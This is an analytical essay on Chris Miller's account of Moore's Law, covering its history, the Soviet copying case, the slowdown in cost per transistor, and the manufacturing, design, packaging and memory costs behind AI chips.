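# Chris Miller on Moore's Law, its slowdown and the cost of AI compute

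## Moore's Law in Miller's history of computing

Chris Miller is an economic historian at the Fletcher School of Tufts University and the author of *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry. He came to the subject from Soviet history. He explained in *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?*, an interview EconoFact published on 2 October 2022, that he wanted to know why a country that could build atomic weapons and put the first satellite into orbit never mastered computing power. Much of his answer concerns how fast computing got cheaper in the West, the subject of Moore's Law.

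### Moore's forecast

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch that represents a 1 when it is on and a 0 when it is off. All digital computing consists of operations on those two digits. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. In a chip factory, called a fab, machines coat a disc of silicon with light-sensitive chemicals, project a pattern of light onto the coating, and etch the pattern into the material beneath. They repeat these steps many times before cutting the disc into separate chips.

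In 1965, the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, head of research at the young Californian firm Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, he drew a line through five points, from 1959 to 1964. Each point showed the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component.

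Putting more components on a chip spreads the expense of handling and packaging it, so each component costs less. But a more complex circuit has more places where a defect can ruin it, so the yield, the share of chips that work, goes down. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number of components, which Moore put at about 50 in 1965. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component down to a tenth, so a chip would hold twenty times as many components and cost twice as much to make. He extended the trend to 1975 and arrived at 65,000 components.

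Miller also states the law in terms of cost. He told EconoFact that Moore noticed the number of transistors per chip that gave "the lowest cost per transistor" was doubling each year. A few sentences later, Miller describes a doubling of "computing power", which is a looser claim. Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, and *Moore on Moore*, a history of the law in the newsletter The Chip Letter, points out that the link between that number and a computer's performance is complicated.

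In 1975 Moore looked at newer data and slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Most people now quote this version, sometimes with the earlier date, as Heffernan did in *The global might of the tiny chip*, a review of Miller's book. The equally popular figure of 18 months came from Dave House, Moore's colleague at Intel, who was estimating how often computer performance would double.

Miller says Moore's Law is "not a law, it's actually a prediction", and so its rate could change over time. The word also fits because nothing in physics requires transistor counts to double on a schedule, and the schedule held partly because companies planned around it. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation and selling chips. Intel could keep to the schedule only if other firms developed the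 materials and equipment it needed, so Moore promoted the law to them as well. Mollick (2006) describes the resulting circle, in which firms base their production goals on the law and then measure their progress by it, though he also thought the law's reputation did not quite match its record.

Miller's figures imply that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every 22 to 23 months, on average, between 1961 and 2020. Fairchild announced a chip with four transistors in 1961, and the processor in Apple's iPhone 12 of 2020 had 11.8 billion. That is a 2.95-billion-fold increase, or about 31.5 doublings in 59 years. If the annual doubling of 1965 had held throughout, the 2020 chip would have had some 2.3 quintillion transistors, about 200 million times as many as it did. An average based on two end points hides any change of speed between them, including the slowdown of recent years. Smaller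 transistors account for only part of the growth, and in 1975 Moore also credited larger chips and cleverer layout.

Miller told EconoFact that the price of computing or storing a piece of data had fallen "something around a billionfold since 1960". A billion is just under 2 to the power 30, so the price halved about 30 times in 62 years, or once every 25 months. This nearly matches the rate at which transistor counts doubled, as it should if the price of a typical chip stays roughly level. The billion is a round number, though, and the example in Miller's book does not quite reach it. He compares an Intel memory chip of 1970, which held 1,024 bits and cost about $20, with a $20 USB stick that holds well over a billion bits today. At exactly a billion bits, the price per bit would have fallen only a millionfold. A billionfold fall since 1970 would require a 128-gigabyte stick at that price.

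### The loop between markets and miniaturisation

In *Der Chip-Krieg*, the German edition of *Chip War*, Miller begins the industry's story with Fairchild's first integrated circuits, which had no market. They cost fifty times as much to make as the same circuits wired together from separate parts.

In spacecraft and missiles, size, weight and power mattered more than price. An engineer at the MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo guidance computer worked out that the machine would be as big as a refrigerator and use more electricity than the whole spacecraft was likely to have. In November 1962 the laboratory's head, Charles Stark Draper, chose Fairchild's chips, which would make the computer a third smaller and lighter. That autumn the Air Force also began looking for a computer to guide its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won the order by promising twice the computing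 power at half the weight. By the end of 1964 it had delivered 100,000 circuits to the programme, and in 1965 the Minuteman programme accounted for a fifth of all chips sold worldwide.

If anything, Miller understates the state's role. According to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*, the Defense Department and NASA were almost the only customers for integrated circuits in the first four years of production, and the Air Force largely paid for the leading-edge chip factory that Texas Instruments opened in 1961.

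Prices meanwhile fell fast. One Fairchild circuit dropped from $120 in December 1961 to $15 the following October. In May 1964 *Electronics* (1964) reported that Fairchild had cut the price of some types from $25 to $5, and that some observers were calling it a price war. According to Miller, Fairchild co-founder Robert Noyce cut the price of $20 chips to $2 in the mid-1960s. He sometimes sold them below cost, hoping that more customers would try them.

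Noyce was betting on commercial buyers who did not yet exist. In 1965 he conceded that more than 95 percent of Fairchild's circuits went to the military or the space programme, and the military bought 72 percent of the whole industry's output that year. Yet he turned down most military research contracts so that he could set the firm's research priorities himself. The first integrated circuit made for the commercial market went into a Zenith hearing aid, but it had originally been designed for a NASA satellite. Commercial demand grew quickly. In *In the Trenches of the Chip War*, a long review of Miller's book, muellerfreitag notes that by 1968 the government's share of shipments had fallen to 37 percent and the computer industry was buying as many chips as the military.

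Civilian revenue then paid for the research and machinery needed to make the next, denser generation of chips. Those chips cost less per transistor, which led to new uses and more revenue. "Semiconductor economics requires massive scale, which in turn enables larger investment in R&D", Miller said in Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*. The Chip Letter describes the same cycle and adds that it depends on sales continuing to grow, because each generation of fab costs more than the last.

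### The Soviet copying case

The Soviet Union is Miller's main example of a country outside this loop. In the 1960s its leaders built up Zelenograd, a closed city near Moscow, as a centre for microelectronics. Soviet engineers copied American designs such as Texas Instruments' integrated circuits, a policy that SuperSummary's study guide to the book links to the official Alexander Shokin. Copying had worked well enough for atomic weapons, whose designs changed slowly.

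Miller argues that chips were different for two reasons. Engineers could not learn how to make a chip just by stealing one, because much of the know-how stayed inside one company and was often not written down. And by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a design, the Americans had moved on. If transistor counts double every year and a perfect copy takes three years, each copy has an eighth as many transistors as the American chips available when it is finished. Miller concludes in the book that stealing last year's design was not "such a hopeless strategy" in any other industry. He told Freethink that the Soviets "succeeded in copying, but copying left them behind the curve".

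He names other causes too. The Soviet Union had no large civilian market and no access to cheap labour in Southeast Asia or technical expertise in Europe and Japan. Its factories excelled "in quantity but not in quality or purity", according to a passage an-cheon quotes in notes on *Chip War*.

Kenneth Flamm (2024), an economist at the University of Texas at Austin and MIT, objects in a review of *Chip War* that Miller never considers the learning curve, the fall in the cost of making a chip as a producer's cumulative output grows. Economists usually write the relation as c = c₁ × Q^(−b), where c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is the total number made so far, and b is the speed of learning. Each doubling of Q then cuts the unit cost by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20, a firm that has made eight times as many chips as its rival is three doublings ahead and pays 0.8 × 0.8 ×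 0.8, or about half, as much per chip. Early entrants kept this kind of advantage for a long time. Flamm points out that individual chip firms also tried to let others pay for the research and then follow quickly, and typically did badly.

The charge of omission is a little too strong. *Chip War* has a chapter on trial and error at Texas Instruments, where engineers ran thousands of experiments with temperatures and chemicals. Morris Chang, who later founded the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, took over a production line there with a yield close to zero and raised it sharply within months. Miller later writes that whichever company made the most chips "had a built-in advantage, improving its yield". But he does not apply the idea to the Soviet Union, where it would have been most useful.

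With a learning curve, the Soviets would have had higher costs even if American chips had stopped improving, because they started later and had less production experience. They sold mainly to their own military, so they gained experience slowly. Soviet engineers would have had the same cost problem if they had designed original chips. The order to copy, which Flamm says Miller presents as one powerful bureaucrat's poor judgment, was therefore probably less decisive than the lack of a mass market, which Miller himself stresses.

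Flamm's account of the Soviet record fits this reading. CIA analysts rated Soviet chips well below American ones, but noted that they were comparing commercial products. In the mid-1980s the National Security Agency found listening devices inside typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow. The devices dated to the mid-1970s, and their circuits reportedly impressed the agency's engineers. Soviet industry could evidently make good chips in small numbers and at great expense for its most sensitive military uses, while civilian producers suffered from poor quality and shortages. Low production volume explains that pattern better than an inability to keep up with advancing technology.

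In the American half of the story, the price fell from $120 to $15 in ten months, which is three halvings. Moore expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth in five years, or one halving every 18 months, so denser chips cannot account for a fall that steep. Better yields from the learning curve and Noyce's aggressive pricing probably caused most of the drop, so Moore's Law probably contributed little to the first turn of Miller's loop.

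### Sequence and cause

A narrative history is good evidence of the order of events and the motives behind them. Miller can show that Noyce cut prices before a civilian market existed, and that he did so to create one. It is much harder to establish from a narrative how much each cause contributed. Nobody can rerun the 1960s without Apollo to see whether the hearing aid makers and computer firms would have bought chips anyway. The Soviet Union differed from the United States in its customers, suppliers, materials and ministries all at once, so its failure doesn't show how much any one of them mattered.

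Parts of Miller's sequence conflict with his own dates. He credits chip sales to the Apollo programme with turning Fairchild from a small start-up into a firm of a thousand people, and cites a rise in sales from $500,000 in 1958 to $21 million two years later. But Fairchild announced its chips only in 1961, and Draper chose them in November 1962. The growth up to 1960 must have come from something else, presumably single transistors. A month before Draper decided, the price had already fallen to $15, although the MIT engineers had set out to buy chips in quantity for testing in January 1962. The loop still holds, but its first link, from the Apollo order to cheaper chips, is weaker than Miller suggests.

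Flamm also complains that Miller portrays innovation as a steady background trend from outside the story. That portrayal is hard to reconcile with the loop. If sales of one generation of chips pay for the next, the industry itself produces the doubling, and explaining the industry's rise by Moore's Law is partly circular. The pace would also depend on customers continuing to buy enough to cover the rising costs. The Chip Letter similarly says that economics, not physics, is quite likely to end Moore's Law.

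## Miller on the slowdown, and what density and price studies show

Miller, too, thinks cost may stop Moore's Law before physics does. In *Global Tech Supply Chains are as Complex as a Circuit Board*, O'Connor quotes a passage of *Chip War* in which Miller warns that the laws of physics will eventually stop transistors from shrinking. Even before then, he adds, "it could become too costly to manufacture them". He then asks whether the computing power a chip can deliver cost-effectively has already peaked. He gives no direct answer, but says that thousands of engineers and billions of dollars "are betting not".

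He was more definite in William Blair's *Are Microchips the New Oil*, an interview that seems to date from the winter of 2022–23. He put himself "on the optimistic side", saw a fairly clear path to smaller transistors until about 2030, and expected better chip design to bring further gains after that. His example was AI work moving from general-purpose processors to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. He said GPUs didn't necessarily have more transistors but used them "in a smarter way".

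In Global Finance's *The Struggle For The Future Of Computing*, an interview from soon after the book came out, Miller said the world had received "free increases in computing capabilities every single year" for 60 years. If a slowdown meant companies had to start paying for extra computing, he said, the effects would spread across the economy and could be "dramatic for long-term productivity growth". The interviewer summarized his view with the stronger word "devastating". The increases were free only to buyers, however. Miller points out that chip firms spend an unusually large share of their revenue on research, and that Moore's Law depended on this spending to continue.

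Miller's comments in two interviews, both apparently from 2024, are hard to reconcile. McKinsey's *Author Chris Miller on the global influence of semiconductors* asked him for a pessimistic and an optimistic outlook over 18 years. In his "gloomy scenario", progress slows. He said that chipmakers already worked at the scale of nanometres, that keeping up the old rate at an acceptable cost was getting harder, and that the whole economy had come to depend on an "extraordinary free lunch". Yet in Big Think's *The most important piece of technology in your lifetime is this tiny chip*, recorded in July 2024, he said that "there's really no slowdown that's happening".

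His evidence for that was the record of AI chips, whose capabilities had doubled every two years for about a decade. He called this exactly what Moore predicted in 1965, although Moore forecast that the number of components would double every year. A bigger problem is that the record of AI chips is weak evidence about Moore's Law, given Miller's own earlier point about GPUs. If designers can get more AI arithmetic out of the same transistors by arranging them better, AI performance can keep doubling for some time even after transistors stop getting smaller or cheaper.

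In *Chip War 2.0*, a lecture at the World Knowledge Forum, Miller (2024) argued more cautiously that chips would remain central to the contest over AI between the United States and China as long as two trends lasted. AI systems had to keep improving with more training data and computing power, a pattern AI researchers call the scaling laws, and chips had to keep improving at the same rate.

The second condition follows from his account of the Soviet Union. If transistor counts double every two years, a country three years behind makes chips with about 35 percent as many transistors as the leader's, compared with 81 percent if a doubling takes ten years. A slowdown would shrink the American lead even if Chinese engineers worked no faster than before.

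By February 2026 Miller was talking mainly about supply. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, reported by Regan (2026) in *Chips and Chokepoints*, he said that technology executives' main problem was now getting enough chips and electricity. He expected the cost of AI to keep falling. Regan's report does not mention a slowdown in Moore's Law.

### Leakage, tunnelling and the third dimension

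In a transistor, current flows through a channel of silicon between two terminals. A thin layer of insulation separates the channel from a third terminal, the gate, whose voltage turns the current on or off. Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips*, which contains notes on Miller's book, describes two faults that appear as these parts shrink. When the channel is very short, some current leaks through even while the transistor is off. And by the mid-2000s the silicon dioxide insulation was only a couple of atoms thick, so electrons could pass straight through it, an effect called tunnelling.

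The chance of tunnelling rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. It is roughly proportional to e^(−2κd), where d is the barrier's thickness and κ depends on the material. Thinning a silicon dioxide barrier by 0.2 nanometres increases the leakage about tenfold, and thinning it by 0.6 nanometres increases it about a thousandfold. More precise manufacturing cannot remove this effect.

Chipmakers first switched to insulating materials that work in a thicker layer. In the early 2010s they also raised the transistor's channel into a vertical fin with the gate on three sides, which lets the gate shut off the current more completely. The newest designs replace the fin with thin sheets of silicon and wrap the gate all the way around them.

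Miller told Big Think that transistors have three dimensions because engineers are learning to stack them. This conflates two changes, giving transistors a three-dimensional shape and stacking them. Transistors with fins or sheets still sit side by side in a single layer, and their shape mainly controls leakage. Stacking puts one transistor on top of another, so more fit in the same area. Makers of flash memory, which stores files in phones and USB sticks, have stacked memory cells since the 2010s, but the transistors in processors still mostly lie in one layer.

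### Density, cost, speed and energy

Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and cheaper, and they used less power. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every length to 0.7 times its original value, the transistor's area halves. Ideally, C and V also fall to 0.7 times their original values, and f rises by a factor of 1.4. The power per transistor then falls by about half, so each square millimetre of the chip gives off as much heat as before.

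This arrangement ended because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. If V stays fixed in the same calculation, the power per transistor hardly changes while twice as many transistors fit into each square millimetre, so the heat doubles. Manufacturers largely stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip. Density kept rising for years after clock speeds levelled off. Energy efficiency also kept improving, though Miller conceded to Big Think that it improves more slowly than computing capability, which is why chips use more power in total every year.

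TSMC's figures for its 2-nanometre process, which went into volume production in late 2025, show how modest the gains from a new generation have become. Compared with the improved 3-nanometre process of two years earlier, TSMC advertises 10 to 15 percent more speed at the same power, or 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Density rises by at least 15 percent on a typical chip that mixes logic, memory and analogue circuits. At 15 percent every two years, density would take about ten years to double. The density of logic circuits alone rises somewhat more, because memory and analogue circuits are harder to shrink.

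Cost per transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of finished silicon divided by the number of working transistors on it. If density rises by 15 percent and yields stay level, transistors get cheaper only if the cost per square millimetre rises by less than 15 percent.

Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, concluded that this condition no longer holds. He argued that the cost of a wafer per unit of area is rising faster than density because the manufacturing process keeps getting more complex. Hutcheson is an industry analyst who had championed Moore's Law for more than 40 years, so he had no obvious reason to want it to end. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, similarly said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Chips and Future Computing* that density was still increasing but the cost per transistor had stopped falling, and that some people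 claimed it was rising slightly. He added that he didn't run a fab and didn't know the exact numbers. Chipmakers guard those numbers closely, so outsiders have to estimate them.

The distinction between density and cost resolves much of a well-known disagreement. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, said that "Moore's Law's dead", and in the same month Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, called it "alive and well", as The Chip Letter notes. Huang was defending the prices of Nvidia's new graphics cards by arguing that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money.

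Jim Keller, who has designed processors for Apple, AMD, Tesla and Intel, argues that density can still rise a long way. According to his estimate, as Miller summarises it in *Chip War*, thinner fins would allow three times as many transistors, wrapping the gate fully around would double that number, and stacking would multiply the result by eight. Together these steps give a factor of 48, or about five and a half doublings, enough for 11 years at the traditional pace.

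More than half of Keller's doublings come from stacking, which raises density much more than it lowers cost. Each extra layer of transistors needs its own manufacturing steps. If the second layer costs as much to make as the first, the chip has twice the density but the same cost per transistor. Keller's claim about density and Huang's claim about price can therefore both be true.

Miller warned Big Think that people who sell a particular kind of chip have an incentive to declare Moore's Law over by whichever definition suits them. Huang has this incentive because his company sells an alternative to general-purpose processors. Gelsinger had the opposite incentive because Intel's recovery plan depended on making smaller transistors.

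### Specialised chips

Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021), describe how slower progress in general-purpose processors makes specialised chips easier to justify. Specialised chips are expensive to design and serve few customers, so they were seldom worth the money when general-purpose processors improved fast enough to catch up soon. If a specialised chip does one job ten times as fast as a general-purpose processor, and general-purpose processors double in speed every two years, they catch up in under seven years. If doubling takes ten years, catching up takes 33, which makes the design cost much easier to recover.

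Customers with large, uniform workloads then move to specialised chips. General-purpose processors lose revenue and improve more slowly, which leads more customers to leave. This reverses the loop between sales and investment in Miller's history. Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a fast lane for users who can get specialised chips and a slow lane for everyone else.

Miller is more enthusiastic about the same shift. He told Big Think that start-ups and large technology firms were designing chips for particular AI workloads, and that these would be faster and more efficient than general-purpose ones. Both accounts can be true, since AI developers are among the users who benefit from specialised chips. But Miller's warning about productivity concerns the whole economy, including the farms, factories and consumer goods he listed for Global Finance. A firm whose work is too varied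 or too small in scale to justify a specialised chip gains little from progress in AI hardware. Specialisation is also limited, because a better arrangement of transistors brings a large gain only once. After that, even a specialised chip needs better or cheaper transistors to improve much further.

### Flamm's criticism and the price studies

Flamm bases his objection to a steady background trend on the record of density, Miller's measure of Moore's Law. He writes that the pace of density growth fluctuated dramatically, accelerating in the mid-1990s and later slowing. He attributes part of the acceleration to SEMATECH, a research consortium that the American government subsidised from the late 1980s. SEMATECH helped to coordinate the industry's research, and the interval between new generations of manufacturing equipment fell from three years to two. If each generation doubles density, the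 shorter interval raises annual growth from 26 to 41 percent. Over ten years, density would increase 32-fold instead of tenfold.

Flamm also argues that density has lost its meaning as chips become three-dimensional. Density counts devices per unit of area, so a memory chip with 200 layers of cells scores 200 times as high as one with a single layer of the same cells, although no cell has become smaller. Density is still useful to a phone maker who needs to know how much storage fits into a given space, but it is a poor guide to how much each cell costs.

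His further complaint, that the book largely overlooks falling cost, lower energy use and higher speed, is only partly fair. The passage in *Chip War* about the end of shrinking is about cost, and in interviews Miller often describes Moore's Law in terms of cost. He told Global Finance that the average price of a transistor had fallen from many dollars in the 1960s to a fraction of a cent, which greatly understates the fall. He told Big Think that a chip with 10 billion transistors often costs about $50, or half a millionth of a cent per transistor, and called Moore's Law "a law of economics". But in his 2024 lecture he returned to the looser version, a doubling of processing power every two years. The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* defines the law more strictly, as a doubling of the transistors on a chip "of the same size and cost", and reports signs that the trend has slowed.

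Flamm's most important claim is that recent studies find the quality-adjusted price of computer chips no longer falls rapidly. This measure accounts for improvements in the chips, so if a new chip is twice as good as the old one and sells for the same price, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by half. Flamm doesn't name the studies, and economists have disagreed about how to adjust for quality.

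David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel examined Intel's processors in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018). The official US producer price index tracks the price of each model over time. This works well if a company cuts the price of old models when better ones arrive, but Intel largely stopped doing so in the mid-2000s. If an old processor stays at $300 and a new one that is 50 percent faster also goes on sale at $300, the index records no change, although the price per unit of performance has fallen by a third.

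Byrne, Oliner and Sichel instead estimated statistically how price depends on measured performance, and tracked the price of a given level of performance. Their index and the official one agreed closely up to 2004. From 2009 to 2013, theirs fell by 42 percent a year and the official one by 6 percent. Over those four years, the price of processor performance that had cost a dollar fell to about 11 cents by their method and 78 cents by the official one.

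Much of the apparent slowdown in those years was therefore probably a measurement error. But their result cannot support Miller's claim of "no slowdown" in 2024. Their data stop in 2013 and cover one company's processors, and Flamm was writing eleven years later about more recent work. Performance can also improve for reasons other than cheaper transistors, so quality-adjusted prices can fall fast even if Horowitz and Hutcheson are right about cost.

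The fall in chip prices in the 1990s would support Miller's warning about productivity better than anything he cites, but he leaves it out. According to Flamm, chip prices fell at unprecedented rates after 1994, computing equipment became much cheaper, and American productivity grew faster. This suggests that how fast prices fall matters to the wider economy, so a slowdown could do harm long before Moore's Law ends.

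## Why advanced AI chips cost more to make

In Sixth Street's *Chris Miller, Author of "Chip War"*, an interview from about 2023, Miller said the average cost of a transistor had stopped falling about five years earlier, around 2018, and by some estimates was rising slightly. He called this a "key caveat" to his optimism about Moore's Law. Buyers could still get more computing power, he said, but "we finally have to pay" for it. His account agrees with what Horowitz and Hutcheson say about cost.

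An AI accelerator is a chip, usually a GPU, built for AI calculations. Its cost depends on more than its transistors. Chipmakers pay for factories and designs up front and can spread those costs over many chips, but every accelerator also needs its own memory and a package that connects the memory to the processor.

### Fabs

Flamm writes that a leading-edge production line for one-inch wafers cost about $1 million in the mid-1960s, while a leading-edge fab for 12-inch wafers cost $2 billion in 2001 and around $15 billion by 2024. Miller gives higher figures. According to extracts from his book in Energy Skeptic, an advanced fab for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, can cost $20 billion, and he told Sixth Street that a new fab could cost $25 billion. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department put TSMC's planned investment in three Arizona fabs at more than $65 billion, or about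 $22 billion each, which is closer to Miller's range than to Flamm's figure.

Company accounts are good evidence of what a chipmaker spends, but they don't show what a chip costs to make, because chipmakers rarely publish how many wafers each fab produces or what share of the chips work. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the American memory maker planned capital spending of about $20 billion for the year, the same as Miller's figure for one DRAM fab. But Micron spreads this money over sites in several countries, and over flash memory as well as DRAM.

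By Flamm's figures, the cost of a fab doubled about every three years until 2001 and about every eight years after that. Transistors still got much cheaper in the earlier period because each fab's output of transistors grew even faster than its cost. Wafers grew from one inch to 12 inches in diameter, which multiplied their area by 144, and each square millimetre held far more transistors. Chipmakers have not moved to larger wafers since, and density now grows slowly, so even a slower rise in fab costs can push up the cost per transistor.

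Suppose a $20 billion fab makes 50,000 wafers a month for five years, or 3 million in total. Each wafer has to bring in about $6,700 just to recover the cost of the fab, or about $8,800 if investors also want a return of 10 percent a year. If the fab runs half empty, each wafer has to bring in about $13,300 even without the return. These figures exclude wages, materials, electricity and research.

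In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, an interview from about mid-2023, Miller estimated that tools make up around 70 percent of the cost of a cutting-edge fab, and said they cost the same everywhere in the world. In the example, tools account for $4,700 of the $6,700. He said the rest costs more in the United States than in Taiwan for reasons including construction, land, water and slow permits. But if everything except the tools cost 50 percent more, the whole fab would cost only 15 percent more. Running a fab at half capacity doubles the capital cost per wafer, so a steady flow of orders matters more than a cheap location.

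This favours large producers. Flamm counts 17 American makers of integrated circuits in 1965, roughly three dozen leading-edge producers worldwide in 2001, and three by 2024. Miller gives the example of GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker that dropped out in 2018, when it cancelled its 7-nanometre process after spending $1.5 billion on development, with about another $1.5 billion still to spend. By Miller's figures, GlobalFoundries had about 40 percent of TSMC's total capacity. If both companies had used the same share of their capacity for the new process, a $3 billion development bill would have cost GlobalFoundries two and a half times as much per wafer as TSMC.

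Flamm is wrong that the growing concentration of the industry "goes unnoticed" in *Chip War*. Miller writes that GlobalFoundries' exit cut the number of leading-edge logic producers from four to three, and that the dozens of firms that once made DRAM have shrunk to three major ones. He also links the decline to the advantages of scale. A fairer criticism is that Miller doesn't work out how large those advantages are.

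### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The best-known of the expensive tools is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes it. The smallest detail a lithography machine can print is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the manufacturing process. The previous generation of machines used 193-nanometre light. With k at 0.3, the best of them could print details of about 43 nanometres in one pass. Chipmakers printed smaller details by using several passes for a single layer, but each extra pass took time and cost money.

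EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which brings the limit down to about 12 nanometres. To produce it, the machine shoots droplets of tin, each about 30 millionths of a metre wide, through a vacuum at about 200 miles an hour. A laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse warms the tin, and the second turns it into a plasma hundreds of thousands of degrees hot, which gives off the light. This happens 50,000 times a second. Glass absorbs EUV light, so extremely smooth mirrors must direct it, first onto a mask that carries the chip's pattern and then onto the wafer.

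Miller told EconoFact in 2022 that these machines cost $150 million each. In his 2024 lecture, he said the most advanced ones cost over $300 million. On a podcast of Advantest, a maker of chip-testing equipment, Keith Schaub put the price of the newest model at $360 to $380 million (Schaub and Miller, 2024, *Semiconductors and Chris Miller's Chip War*).

The doubled price is for a newer model with larger, more complex optics, which raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. By the formula, the smallest detail shrinks from 12 to about 7 nanometres, so up to 2.8 times as many details could fit into the same area. If one pass through the new machine replaces two passes through the old one at the same speed, the doubled price adds nothing to the cost of printing that layer. The chipmaker may even save money by skipping the etching between the two passes. The machine's price alone is therefore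 weak evidence that chips must get more expensive.

Breakdowns cost more as machines get more expensive. If the purchase price is spread over every hour of five years, a $150 million machine costs about $3,400 an hour and a $350 million machine about $8,000, whether or not it is printing. Miller told Sixth Street that an EUV machine probably has at least a million components. If each of a million components failed once a year, one would fail about every half minute on average.

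Lithography is only one part of the work. Miller told EconoFact that making a chip takes 2,000 steps, and small losses at each step add up. If each step ruined one chip in 10,000, about 82 percent would survive all 2,000 steps, but if each ruined one in 1,000, fewer than 14 percent would. A more complex process therefore costs more both because the chipmaker pays for the additional steps and because it loses more chips.

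### Design

Designing a chip costs almost the same whether the fab makes a thousand copies or a hundred million. Miller writes in one place in his book that designing a leading-edge chip can cost more than $100 million, and in another that it can cost several hundred million.

The most widely quoted estimates of design costs at each process node, or generation of manufacturing technology, come from the consultancy International Business Strategies. It put the cost at about $51 million for a 28-nanometre chip, $298 million at 7 nanometres and $542 million at 5 nanometres. These are rough figures for large, complex chips, and the consultancy does not publish the data behind them. A company that reuses much of an earlier design can spend far less. The upward trend is more reliable than the specific amounts. Flamm also describes design costs as "skyrocketing" but gives no figure.

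In Arm's *Tech Unheard Episode 3*, a January 2025 conversation with Miller, Arm's chief executive Rene Haas said that verification and bug fixes were the "lion's share" of developing a chip. If engineers find an error only after manufacture, they may need new masks and months of extra time. Miller told Noahpinion that the chip industry has fewer start-ups and new products than the software industry because chip prototypes are so expensive.

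A $500 million design adds $50,000 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10,000 of them, $500 if it sells a million, and $5 if it sells 100 million. Apple sold more than 100 million iPhone 12s, all with the same processor. The Pentagon needs few copies of most of its chips, and Miller writes that designing leading-edge chips is now too expensive for all but its most important projects. It buys many of its chips from commercial suppliers instead.

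AI accelerators sell in much smaller numbers than phone processors, so each one has to cover a larger share of the design cost. That cost is easiest to recover for Nvidia, which sells the same chips to many customers, and for cloud companies with enough servers to use a chip of their own. Miller told Schaub that chiplets, small dies meant to be combined, could let more firms design their own chips. A carmaker or a maker of medical devices might buy 19 of the 20 chiplets it needed and design only one itself. He thought it would be a good sign for chiplets if such companies began to design their own systems.

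However, engineers who use 19 ready-made chiplets out of 20 still have to check that all 20 work together. If checking is most of the work, as Haas says, the design cost would not fall by 95 percent. Schaub also asked who would pay when a system made of several companies' chiplets failed. Miller replied that the industry had not yet settled who would set the standards for joining them. Flamm suggests that better design tools, which would lower these fixed costs directly, may now be the world's most critical technology.

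### Joining smaller dies

Packaging used to be a separate and fairly simple last stage of chipmaking. Miller told EconoFact in 2022 that finished chips often went to Malaysia, where workers put them into a ceramic or plastic case. Advanced packaging joins several dies so closely in one package that they work almost as one chip. In 2024 Miller told Schaub that chipmakers such as Intel, TSMC and Samsung were investing the most in it. He saw it and better design as the two main ways to keep making computing more efficient.

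Designers join dies partly because a single die can't grow much larger. A standard EUV machine exposes at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, or 858 square millimetres, and the largest AI dies are already close to that size. The newest EUV machines can expose only half that area at once, which gives designers even more reason to use several dies.

Smaller dies also waste less silicon. In a simple model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies work, compared with 82 percent of 200-square-millimetre dies. If a company tests the small dies before joining four of them into a processor, it throws away only the bad ones and needs about 45 percent less silicon for each working processor. Without testing, all four dies would work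 only 45 percent of the time, so the company would save no silicon.

TSMC and others commonly place the dies side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board. The interposer also connects the processor to its memory. The cost of the interposer and assembly offsets part of the saving in silicon.

Chen's *Advanced packaging emerges as AI's next performance frontier* cites Tony Huang, an analyst at the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES. Huang estimates that going from the 28-nanometre process to A16, one of TSMC's newest, raises the computing power of the largest possible die about 80-fold, and that advanced packaging brings the gain to about 320-fold. Packaging therefore contributes a factor of four, or two doublings out of a little over eight. Much of that factor presumably comes from putting more silicon into each package, which the buyer has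 to pay for, so packaging does not cut the cost of computing fourfold.

### High-bandwidth memory

In his 2024 lecture, Miller called GPUs and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "the currency of the AI era". HBM accounts for most of the silicon in a modern accelerator, but Miller gave no figure for its manufacturing cost in either the lecture or his conversation with Schaub.

HBM consists of DRAM dies stacked beside the processor. Scientific American's *The AI boom has a memory problem* describes stacks of 12 or even 16 layers, with vertical connections running through the silicon. The stack sits on a base die that links it to the interposer. According to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a Micron talk at an engineering conference, the number of data connections to each stack has grown from about 1,000 to about 2,000 in the latest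 generation, HBM4, which lets more data through at once.

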